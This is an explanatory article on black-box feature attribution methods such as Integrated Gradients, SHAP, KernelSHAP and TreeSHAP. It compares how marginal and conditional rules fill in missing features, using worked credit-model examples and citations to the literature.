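# Black-box explanation methods and what they assume about missing features

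## What can be explained from predictions alone, and what needs a model's internals?

A machine-learning model turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output by a rule learned from past data. This rule, which gives an output for any combination of feature values, is the prediction function, or f. A bank's credit model, for example, might estimate an applicant's probability of default from income, existing debt and years in the current job. If the estimate is 12 per cent for an applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, debts of 5,000 euros and two years in the job, then 12 per cent is the value of f for those inputs. The definition of f doesn't specify how the computer calculates the output. The rule may be a weighted sum, in which case anyone can read off what income contributes. Often it is several hundred decision trees added together, or a neural network, and the parameters are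 too many and too entangled for that.

The most common kind of explanation method, feature attribution, gives every feature a number that is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why an applicant got 12 per cent. A global explanation describes the model over a whole population, such as whether the bank's model relies more on income or on debt. Local explanations have a legal use in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), written at the lender Discover, gives that duty as one reason to care which feature an explanation ranks first.

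Most of these methods try the model on invented inputs, and describing where the invented values come from requires some terms from probability. Suppose that, of a bank's 100 applicants, 40 own a home and have a high income, 10 own a home and have a low income, 10 rent and have a high income, and 40 rent and have a low income. Those four shares are the joint distribution of housing and income, which is how often each combination occurs. The marginal distribution of income ignores housing, and here it is 50 high and 50 low. The conditional distribution of income given home ownership covers only the 50 owners, of whom 40, or 80 per cent, have a high income. If income were distributed the same way among owners and renters, the marginal and conditional distributions would match and the two features would be independent, but features of real loan applicants seldom are.

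### Reading the internals, and doing without them

For a neural network, the obvious internal quantity to examine is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes when each feature changes a little. Software computes it by working backwards through the network's layers, which requires the parameters. A well-known flaw of the raw gradient as an explanation is that it can give no credit to a feature that affected the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one feature, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although x alone moved the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a credit score stops rising above a certain income, the gradient would attribute none of a higher earner's score to income.

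Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ (a reference input such as a black image) to the case x that needs explaining:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here i is the feature, α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and the fraction is the slope of f in feature i at that point on the line. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the distance travelled is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which is the whole rise in f. In general, the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property the paper calls completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

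A black-box method needs no access to the model's internals. It sends chosen inputs to the model, reads the outputs and works out each feature's credit from how they vary with the inputs. Familiar examples are LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs, and KernelSHAP, which runs a particular weighted regression on them.

People explain models from predictions alone for practical reasons. The model is often proprietary, so a bank that buys scores from a vendor, or an auditor examining the bank, can only submit applications and see the results. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, add that owners withhold internals for safety and security reasons. A bank choosing between a logistic regression, an ensemble of trees and a neural network also wants to compare them using the same explanation method. Methods built on backpropagation don't work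 on trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps and is flat in between. However, methods that use only predictions are slower and noisier. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, survey 24 algorithms and find that those which work for any model are flexible but random, so two runs can give a feature somewhat different credit, while those written for one type of model are much faster.

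Some explanations that normally need a model's gradients can be approximated from queries alone. The crudest way to estimate a gradient is to raise one feature slightly, query the model again and divide the change in output by the change in input. Cai and Wunder use a method better suited to images. They pick points along the line from baseline to image, add random noise to each, query the model and weight each output by the noise added to its input. A pixel gets a positive slope if higher noise values at that pixel tend to go with higher outputs. Multiplying each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline approximates Integrated Gradients without access to the network's internals.

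The query-only method, using 5,000 queries per explanation, was scored by deleting pixels in order of credit, highest first, and recording the average share of the model's confidence that was lost. On handwritten digits it scored 0.947, against 0.943 for Integrated Gradients with true gradients. On photographs, which have far more pixels, it scored 0.795 against 0.881, though the gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. The gap also shrank, to 0.906 against 0.916, when the test filled the deleted pixels with random noise instead of baseline values, so part of the comparison depends on the filling. Still, access to the parameters seems mostly to reduce the number of queries needed here, because the gradient depends only on the model's input-output function f, and enough queries will recover it approximately.

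### Implementation invariance

That suggests a more useful question than whether a method reads the internals, namely whether its answer depends on them. Sundararajan and colleagues turned this into a requirement, implementation invariance: if two models give equal outputs for all inputs, every explanation of one must be identical to the corresponding explanation of the other. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition in which the wiring does not figure. A network with more parameters than it needs can also compute one function under several different settings, and training may land on any of them depending on where it started. Few users would want an applicant's list of reasons to change with that accident. (Someone who wants to know how the network does its calculation has a different question, and for that purpose invariance is no virtue.)

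Integrated Gradients uses a network's internals, but it gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function f, because slopes depend only on f. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score back through the layers by their own rules, can give different attributions for such networks. Both methods replace slopes with differences over a finite step. The chain rule guarantees that slopes come out the same however a calculation is broken up, but it does not generally hold for these differences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists one version of DeepLIFT as invariant, which is hard to reconcile with Sundararajan and colleagues' counterexample unless the allowed networks are restricted.

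Methods that only query the model are automatically invariant, provided they choose their queries without looking inside it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SHAP as invariant. This is true of SHAP as its inventors defined it, but not of one of its most popular algorithms. Seeing why requires the formula behind SHAP.

### The Shapley value

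SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule for dividing money. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked how to share a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. In the explanation of a model the players are the features, the profit is the model's output, and turning up means that the feature's value is known. The credit for feature i is

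$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all features and n is their number. S is a set of known features that does not include i, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the output assigned to the model when only the features in S are known, so the square bracket holds the change in output when i becomes known as well. An exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction weights each change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features become known one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that i brings, over all orders.

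Suppose a lending model estimates default risk from income and debt. The estimate is 10 per cent with neither feature known, 16 with only income known, 12 with only debt known, and 24 with both known. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 9. Debt adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its credit is 5. The two credits add up to the 14 points between 10 and 24. With 20 features there are more than a million sets of known features to evaluate, which is why so much of the literature concerns approximations.

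Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the difference between v with every feature known and v with none known. Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that always change v by the same amount. The dummy axiom requires zero credit for a feature that never changes v. Additivity, also called linearity, requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits under those two. This lets software explain an ensemble tree by tree and add up the results.

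All four axioms are statements about v. A trained model supplies f, which needs a value for every feature, so v(S) is undefined until someone decides what the output is when some values are missing. Even the dummy axiom guarantees no credit for a feature that f never uses only if v is defined so that such a feature makes no difference.

### Two trees that compute one function

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, an algorithm for decision trees and ensembles of them, computes v(S) from the structure of the tree. A decision tree checks one condition at a time, such as whether income is above 30,000, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf that holds an output. The algorithm follows the applicant's value when the condition involves a known feature. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went that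 way. The trained model already stores those counts, so the user doesn't need to supply any data, and the calculation is fast.

The weights, however, depend on the order in which a tree tests the features. Filom and colleagues construct two trees that show the effect. Both use two features, X₁ and X₂, which lie between −1 and 1. The output is 2.03 whenever X₂ is negative, 1 when X₂ is positive and X₁ negative, and 2 when both are positive. One tree tests X₂ first and the other tests X₁ first, but they agree on every input. In the 27 per cent of cases where X₁ is negative and X₂ positive, the output is 1 against an average of 1.74, which leaves a shortfall of 0.74 to distribute between the features. With the paper's parameters, the credits are as follows.

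| Method and tree | Credit for X₁ | Credit for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that asks about X₂ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that asks about X₁ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal Shapley values, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

X₁ lowers the output most in the first tree, and X₂ does in the second. (The paper ranks by signed value, which reverses both rankings, but they still differ between the trees.) The rankings differ because the two trees compute v differently. When only X₂ is known, and is positive, the first tree splits on X₂ and then averages over X₁ among cases with a positive X₂, which gives 1.59. The second tree splits first on X₁, which is missing, so it averages over all cases, with 60 per cent on one side of the split and 40 per cent on the other, which gives 1.40. The first result is a conditional average and the second a marginal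 one, and which of them a feature gets depends on its place in the tree. Chen and colleagues classify the algorithm as a biased estimate of the conditional version. Filom and colleagues show that in general it converges to neither version, however large the training set.

Training could produce either tree, because in the paper's example the two are almost equally good by the usual criteria for choosing a split, and a slightly different sample could change which one is chosen. If a lender reported the top factor to declined applicants, that factor would depend partly on which question the software happened to put first. The explanation can also change in a worse way than a reversed ranking. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) has a pair of equivalent trees for which the algorithm gives the same feature positive credit in one and negative credit in the other.

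How often this matters in practice depends partly on a software setting. TreeSHAP also has a marginal version, called "interventional", which fills in missing features from data the user provides and depends only on f and that data. According to the SHAP documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which uses the marginal version if the user passes in a background sample and otherwise uses the path-dependent version, which depends on the layout of the trees. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, describes recent releases as defaulting to the marginal version, but this is true only when the user passes in a background sample. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python library, defaults to the path-dependent version. Readers therefore can't tell which quantity a study computed if it reports only that it used TreeSHAP.

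### What the queries add

The marginal version replaces the dependence on the trees' layout with a dependence on the background sample. Every method that works from outputs has a similar dependence, because it has to choose which inputs to give f, and the credits depend on that choice as well as on f. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 existing methods into one framework that defines each method by three choices, one of which is how it removes features. Sarpong and Commey state that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions.

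In one of their examples, f multiplies two features, and the output to be explained is 1, at the point (1, 1). If missing features take the value 0, the Shapley calculation uses the outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets a credit of one half. If the reference point is (1, 0) instead, the first feature already has its final value, so the second gets all the credit. Both calculations use correct outputs, but nothing in f determines which reference point to use.

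## What does it mean to remove a feature from a model that needs every input?

A bank's credit model can't score an application with a blank income box. To find out what income contributed to a score, an explanation method usually puts some other value in the box, runs the model and treats the output as the score of an applicant whose income is unknown. Researchers call this removing the feature, although the model still receives a complete set of inputs. Covert and colleagues describe a method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it studies and how it summarises the results.

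The removal rule has to supply an output for every set S of known features. Covert and colleagues require the output to equal f(x) when every feature is known. When some are missing, they require that it not depend on the values those features had in the input being explained. Methods that blur part of a photograph break this second condition, because a large object such as a mountain stays visible through the blur.

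Most methods explain the prediction itself and set v(S) = F(x_S), the model's output when only the values x_S are known. Others explain the model's error and set v(S) = −ℓ(F(x_S), y), where y is the true outcome and ℓ measures the error. The minus sign gives positive credit to features that make the prediction more accurate. Suppose that revealing an applicant's debts always raises the estimated risk of default. Debt then gets positive credit for the prediction whether or not the applicant defaults, but it gets positive credit for the error only if the applicant does default. Averaging the error over a population gives a global explanation.

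The summary turns the outputs for many sets of features into one number per feature. In the earlier lending example, removing one feature at a time from the full set gives income 12 points and debt 8, while adding one at a time to the empty set gives them 6 and 2. The Shapley values add up to the 14 points that need explaining, but neither of these pairs does. Some methods select a set of features instead of giving each one a number, such as the smallest part of an image that keeps the output above a threshold.

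Any removal rule can go with any behaviour and any summary. Covert and colleagues programmed 80 combinations, 68 of which nobody had published before.

### Seven removal rules

In the formulas below, x is the case being explained, S̄ is the set of missing features, X is a randomly chosen member of the population, and 𝔼 is an average over random draws.

The simplest rule puts a fixed reference value r in place of each missing feature:

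$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

Replacing missing features with a reference value r needs one query per set of features and involves no sampling error, but the credits depend heavily on r. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. They explain its prediction for a man, with zero as the reference value. If the data code men as 0, gender gets no credit. If the data code men as 1, and the model's coefficients change to match, gender gets −10, although both versions give every person the same prediction. Using the mean as the reference removes this dependence on coding for a linear model. However, the mean of a gender variable represents a person who is part male and part female, and a nonlinear model's output for such an input could be anything.

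An average over many replacement values avoids relying on a single one. The crudest version draws each missing feature from a uniform distribution, in which every value between the lowest and highest in the data is equally likely:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, U_{\bar S})\big], \qquad U_j \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\min_j, \max_j)$$

This ignores how common each value is. If one applicant in the data earns two million euros, about half of the invented applicants earn more than a million.

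Drawing each missing feature from its own marginal distribution fixes that problem:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, \tilde X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad \tilde X_j \sim p(X_j) \text{ independently for each } j$$

Incomes now occur as often as they do in the data, but the draws ignore every relation between features. The marginal approach, in the sense most of the literature gives the term, keeps some of those relations. It takes the values of all missing features together from one real case:

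$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

The sum runs over the m cases in the background sample, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th of them. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 loan applicants own a home and have a low income. Suppose the model also uses debt, and only debt is known. Drawing home ownership and income jointly produces a low-income homeowner 10 per cent of the time, as in the data. Drawing them independently does so 25 per cent of the time, because half the applicants own a home and half have a low income.

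Each term of the sum is the fixed-reference rule with one background case as the reference. Since Shapley values are additive, the marginal Shapley values are the average of the fixed-reference Shapley values over the background sample. Some algorithms compute them this way.

The marginal approach still ignores any relation between the known features and the missing ones. The conditional approach takes it into account:

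$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

If an applicant is known to own a home but their income is missing, the marginal approach fills in a high income half of the time. The conditional approach does so 80 per cent of the time, which is the share of real homeowners with high incomes. The data seldom contain enough cases that match the known values exactly, so in practice practitioners have to estimate either the conditional distribution or the model's average output directly.

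Two further rules invent no values for f at all. One trains a separate model on each set of features, and uses its output:

$$v(S) = f_S(x_S)$$

With 20 features, training a separate model for each subset requires more than a million models, and most of the outputs come from models other than the one being explained. The best possible prediction of an outcome Y from the features in S is 𝔼[Y | X_S]. This equals the average of the best full predictions, 𝔼[Y | X], over all cases with those known values. Retraining and the conditional approach would therefore agree if every model were the best possible for its features, but real models fall short of that in different ways.

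The last rule trains one extra model, a surrogate g, to imitate f when some inputs are hidden:

$$v(S) = g(x_S), \qquad g \text{ chosen to minimise } \; \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big(f(X) - g(X_S)\big)^2\Big]$$

Each training step takes a case from the data, hides a random set of its features behind a marker value that never occurs in the data, and adjusts the surrogate g to bring its output closer to f's output for the complete case. Many complete cases look the same once some features are hidden, and the guess with the smallest squared error is the average of f over those cases. A perfectly trained surrogate therefore gives the conditional value function, and training it requires only f's outputs and a set of data. But the choice of hidden features must not depend on the case, or the pattern of hidden features reveals information about the case. Covert and colleagues raise this problem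 for L2X, which trains its surrogate together with a second model that chooses the features for each case.

They also arrange several of these rules as successive approximations, starting from the conditional approach, which they prove is the only one consistent with both the data distribution and the laws of probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \;\approx\; f\big(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\big)$$

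The first step, which moves to the marginal approach, is exact if the known and missing features are independent. The second step, which uses the mean as a reference value, is exact if f is also linear. The two assumptions rarely hold together for models that need explaining.

### Which methods use which rule

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) classify all 26 methods in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter account of the framework. The table gives a selection.

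| Method | What replaces the missing features | Behaviour studied | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (images) | Zero | Prediction | Remove one at a time |
| LIME (images) | Reference value, such as grey | Prediction | Fit an additive model |
| IME, 2010 version | Uniform draws | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Independent draws for each feature | Prediction | Shapley value |
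| KernelSHAP | Joint draws from the data (marginal) | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Joint draws from the data (marginal) | Error over a dataset | Remove one at a time |
| SHAP as first defined | Draws given the known features (conditional) | Prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Draws given the known features (conditional) | Error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| IME, 2009 version | Separate model for each set | Prediction | Shapley value |
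| Leave-one-covariate-out | Separate model for each set | Error over a dataset | Remove one at a time |
| L2X | Surrogate model | Difference from f's full output | Select the best set of fixed size |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Average over the tree's branches | Prediction | Shapley value |

SHAP and KernelSHAP are on different rows because Lundberg and Lee defined v with the conditional average, which is hard to compute, and proposed the marginal average as a practical substitute. Both definitions are still in use. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP in terms of conditional averages, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common open-source packages use marginal averages. Convenience partly explains the use of marginal averages. *InstaSHAP*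 (2025) notes that reference values and marginal draws have been the easiest to use because they work directly on an existing model.

The removal rule matters more in some cases than in others. Covert and colleagues compared six rules on US census data, using a tree-based model that predicted from 12 features whether a person earned over 50,000 dollars. The data were small enough that they could train a separate model on every set of features. Across 256 people, fixed reference values and uniform draws gave explanations very different from those of the other rules. Joint and independent draws gave nearly identical explanations, so either the features depend on each other only weakly or the model makes little use of the dependence. The surrogate's explanations were closest to those from the separate models, as they should be if both approximate the conditional average.

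In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value on five datasets about financial and medical risk. Joint and independent draws again agreed with each other, but the conditional version differed from both. (The paper's label for independent draws, "Joint-Marginal", is easy to misread.) In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, no version reliably made decisions more accurate. Reviewers rated the explanations from independent draws clearest and those from a reference value of zero least clear. The clarity of an explanation to reviewers is therefore weak evidence that its removal rule was a good one.

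### Two features, worked in full

The marginal and conditional approaches can disagree once a model has two features. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.8. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁, so it never uses the second feature. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 2.

With two features the Shapley formula gives both of its terms a weight of one half:

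$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big]$$

The marginal approach gives these four outputs:

- With neither feature known, v(∅) is the average of 2X₁ over the population, which is 2 × 0 = 0.
- With only the first known, x₁ = 1 and f ignores whatever fills the second place, so v({1}) = 2.
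- With only the second known, the method sets x₂ to 1 and draws X₁ without regard to it. The average of X₁ is still 0, so v({2}) = 0.
- With both known, v({1,2}) = f(1, 1) = 2.

The credits follow:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(2-0) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0$$

The conditional approach changes only v({2}), because it averages over the distribution of X₁ given x₂ = 1. Two standard normal variables with correlation 0.8 satisfy X₁ = 0.8X₂ + 0.6Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X₂. (The coefficient 0.6 gives X₁ a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.) Given x₂ = 1, the average of X₁ is 0.8, so v({2}) = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The other three outputs stay at 0, 2 and 2.

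| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 0 | 1.6 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 |

The credits become

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(2-1.6) = 1.2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.6-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0.8$$

Both pairs add up to 2, the difference between the output and the average output. Under the conditional approach, the second feature gets 0.8 although f never uses it. Knowing only that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1.6, and x₂ gets credit for that increase in the half of the orders where it becomes known first. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because x₂ changes v.

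The other removal rules each give one of these two results. A reference value of zero (the mean here) and independent draws both give the marginal credits, because f is linear in one feature, so only the average of the filled-in values matters. A perfectly trained surrogate that sees only x₂ would output 1.6x₂, which gives the conditional credits.

To see what the correlation does, replace 0.8 with ρ. The conditional output v({2}) becomes 2ρ, and the credits are

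$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12(2 - 2\rho) = 2 - \rho, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 \cdot 2\rho = \rho$$

At ρ = 0 the conditional credits are 2 and 0, the same as the marginal credits. At ρ = 1 the two features are identical and get 1 each. At ρ = −0.8 the credits are 2.8 and −0.8. Knowing only that x₂ = 1 lowers the expected value of x₁, and with it the expected output, so x₂ gets negative credit. x₁ then gets more than 2 because the credits must still sum to 2.

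Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional credits for any linear model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with two such features:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1)$$

The terms with ρ cancel when the two credits are added, so correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. When ρ is zero, each feature's credit is its coefficient times its value, which is the marginal answer. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proves the corresponding result for a linear model with any number of independent features, where each feature's credit is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

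The two definitions of v coincide for every f, linear or not, if the known and missing features are independent, because the distribution of the missing features given the known ones is then just their marginal distribution. Rozenfeld states the condition as features being uncorrelated, which is enough for jointly normal features but not in general. For example, if X₁ is standard normal and X₂ is its square, the two are uncorrelated even though X₁ determines X₂.

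Joint and independent draws give different results for a model that multiplies its inputs, f = x₁x₂. For the same two features, with correlation 0.8, and the same case (1, 1), the model's output is 1. When neither feature is known, the average output is 0 with independent draws but 0.8 with joint draws, because the average product of two such features is their correlation. When one feature is known, the average is 0 with either kind of draw. Each feature's credit is therefore 0.5 with independent draws and ½(0 − 0.8) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.1 with joint draws.

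The conditional approach also starts from 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when one feature becomes known, so each feature gets ½(0.8 − 0.8) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.1. The marginal approach gives the same credits, even though its value function differs, because the two features are interchangeable and split the same total of 0.2 evenly under either approach. This is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two approaches give different Shapley values whenever features are dependent.

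## Why ignore the known features when filling in the missing ones?

The marginal approach fills in an applicant's missing income by drawing from the incomes of all applicants, even when this applicant is known to own a home. Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it only as a substitute for the conditional average, which would take home ownership into account. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal average is itself the right definition.

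### KernelSHAP step by step

KernelSHAP computes marginal Shapley values for any model it can query. It needs the prediction function f, the case to explain and a background sample.

1. It chooses sets of known features. By default SHAP uses 2n + 2,048 sets for n features. With 10 features that is enough for all 1,024 possible sets, but with 20 features it covers 2,088 out of about a million.
2. For each set S, it makes one copy of the case per background row and overwrites the missing features with that row's values.
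3. It runs the model on the copies and averages the outputs. The average is the estimate of v(S).
4. It fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are known. The coefficients are the credits.

The regression minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_{S}\Big[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big]^2 k(S), \qquad k(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

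The binomial coefficient in k(S) is the number of sets the same size as S. With 10 features, a set with either one known feature or one missing feature has a weight of 0.1, while a set with five known features has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the credits to add up to exactly v(N) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression gives the Shapley values when it uses these weights and includes every set.

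The earlier lending example can serve as a check. The estimated risk was 10 per cent with neither feature known, 16 with income, 12 with debt and 24 with both. The credits must add up to 14, and the two one-feature sets have equal weights, so the regression minimises (6 − φ₁)² + (2 − φ₂)². Since 6 and 2 add up to only 8, the best fit adds 3 to each. Income gets 9 and debt gets 5, the same credits as the Shapley formula gave.

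The number of model evaluations per explanation is the number of sets times the number of background rows, as *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) points out. With 20 features, the default number of sets and 100 background rows, that is 208,800 evaluations. Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP also selects ten features by default and gives the rest zero, so in a model with 30 features, at least 20 get no credit, whatever their influence.

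### Setting an input and observing a feature

Janzing and colleagues take their argument from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of homeowners have a high income, so a bank that learns an applicant owns a home has reason to expect a high income. But if a clerk changes the housing entry on the form from "rents" to "owns", the income entry stays the same.

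A trained model only ever receives the form. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the applicant's real characteristics from the entries that go into the model. Normally the two agree. The entries cause the output, in the sense that changing an entry can change what the program computes. Setting the entries in S to the values x_S cuts their link to the applicant's real characteristics and leaves all other entries alone, so those keep their usual joint distribution:

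$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Y is the model's output, and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument also favours drawing the missing features jointly rather than independently, because nobody has interfered with the relations among them.

The derivation works whether owning a home makes people richer, high incomes lead people to buy homes, or some third factor explains both. The resulting credits also satisfy the dummy property, which means that a feature f never uses gets zero credit for any background sample, as Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game*.

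However, this intervention changes only the model's inputs, not the world they describe. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines credits that account for causal relations among the features. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature, season would get credit for the extra rentals that warmer weather brings, because changing winter to summer would also raise the temperature. Under the marginal approach, changing the season entry leaves the temperature entry as it was, so season gets credit only for its direct effect on the output. Calculating the total effect requires at least a partial causal diagram of the features, which many users don't have.

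The derivation is correct for someone who wants to know how the program responds to its inputs. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to know what an applicant's home ownership suggests about their predicted risk, because that person is observing the feature's value rather than setting it. Janzing and colleagues call the conditional approach flawed because they think feature attribution should answer the first question. Someone with the second question can accept their derivation and still prefer conditional credits.

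### Linear models and the experiments

For a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, the marginal credits have a simple form. A known feature contributes βⱼxⱼ to v(S), and a missing one contributes βⱼ𝔼[Xⱼ]. When feature i becomes known, v therefore changes by the same amount whichever other features are known, and the average over all orders is that amount:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

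Suppose each additional thousand euros of income lowers the predicted default risk by 0.2 percentage points. An applicant who earns 40,000 euros, where the average is 50,000, then gets a credit of +2 points for income. The marginal approach gives this result however strongly the features depend on each other, whereas the conditional approach guarantees it only for independent features. (Lundberg and Lee state the formula together with a baseline of β₀. The baseline should be the average output, which equals β₀ only if the terms βⱼ𝔼[Xⱼ] add up to zero.)

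Janzing and colleagues use the formula, coefficient times (value minus mean), as the correct answer in their experiments. In the first, they drew three jointly normal features with mean zero and a random covariance matrix, set one coefficient of a linear model to zero and drew the other two at random. They repeated this 1,000 times, computed marginal and conditional Shapley values from 1,000 draws, and recorded how far each value was from the correct answer. The second experiment used ten features, three with a coefficient of zero. In both, the marginal errors cluster near zero and the conditional errors spread much more widely. They show the results only as histograms, without average errors.

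The third experiment used 10,299 records of smartphone sensor readings from people walking, sitting and so on. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four of the 561 features at random and trained a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three. They computed the Shapley values from the first 1,000 records and took the means from all of them. The marginal credits were again closer to the values given by the formula.

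But the formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the comparison strongly favored the marginal approach. Its only error here is the coefficient times the difference between the background sample's mean and the true mean. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 1,000 independent draws is typically off by about 0.03. The error is exactly zero for features with a coefficient of zero, which is why the paper's most precise results come from those features.

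The conditional "errors", by contrast, would remain with unlimited data. In the earlier example with f = 2x₁ and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives credits of 2 and 0, while the exact conditional credits are 1.2 and 0.8. The experiment would count this difference as an error of 0.8 for each feature. If the conditional values were the reference instead, the marginal approach would have the same errors. On the sensor data, the conditional credits also contain real estimation error, because Janzing and colleagues had to approximate the conditional distribution. The experiments show that the two definitions differ noticeably on dependent data, but they provide no evidence about which is right.

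Janzing and colleagues could reply that nobody needs a theory to read a linear model, since each feature has its own term and obviously deserves credit for it. This intuition is reasonable, and for many people it may be the best reason to prefer the marginal approach. But it assumes that a feature can get credit only through its own term, and defenders of the conditional approach reject that assumption.

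### Does conditioning confuse correlation with causation?

Rozenfeld, who works at the lender Capital One, went further in 2024 and called the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". Rozenfeld compares the approach with a variant of the Shapley value that counts only the orders in which causes become known before their effects. In the example with f = 2x₁, the conditional output is 0 when nothing is known, 2 when only x₁ is known, 1.6 when only x₂ is known, and 2 when both are known. If X₁ causes X₂, only the order with x₁ first counts, so x₁ gets a credit of 2 and x₂ gets 0. If X₂ causes X₁, only the order with x₂ first counts, so x₂ gets 1.6 and x₁ gets the remaining 0.4. Averaging the two cases gives 1.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, which are the ordinary conditional credits.

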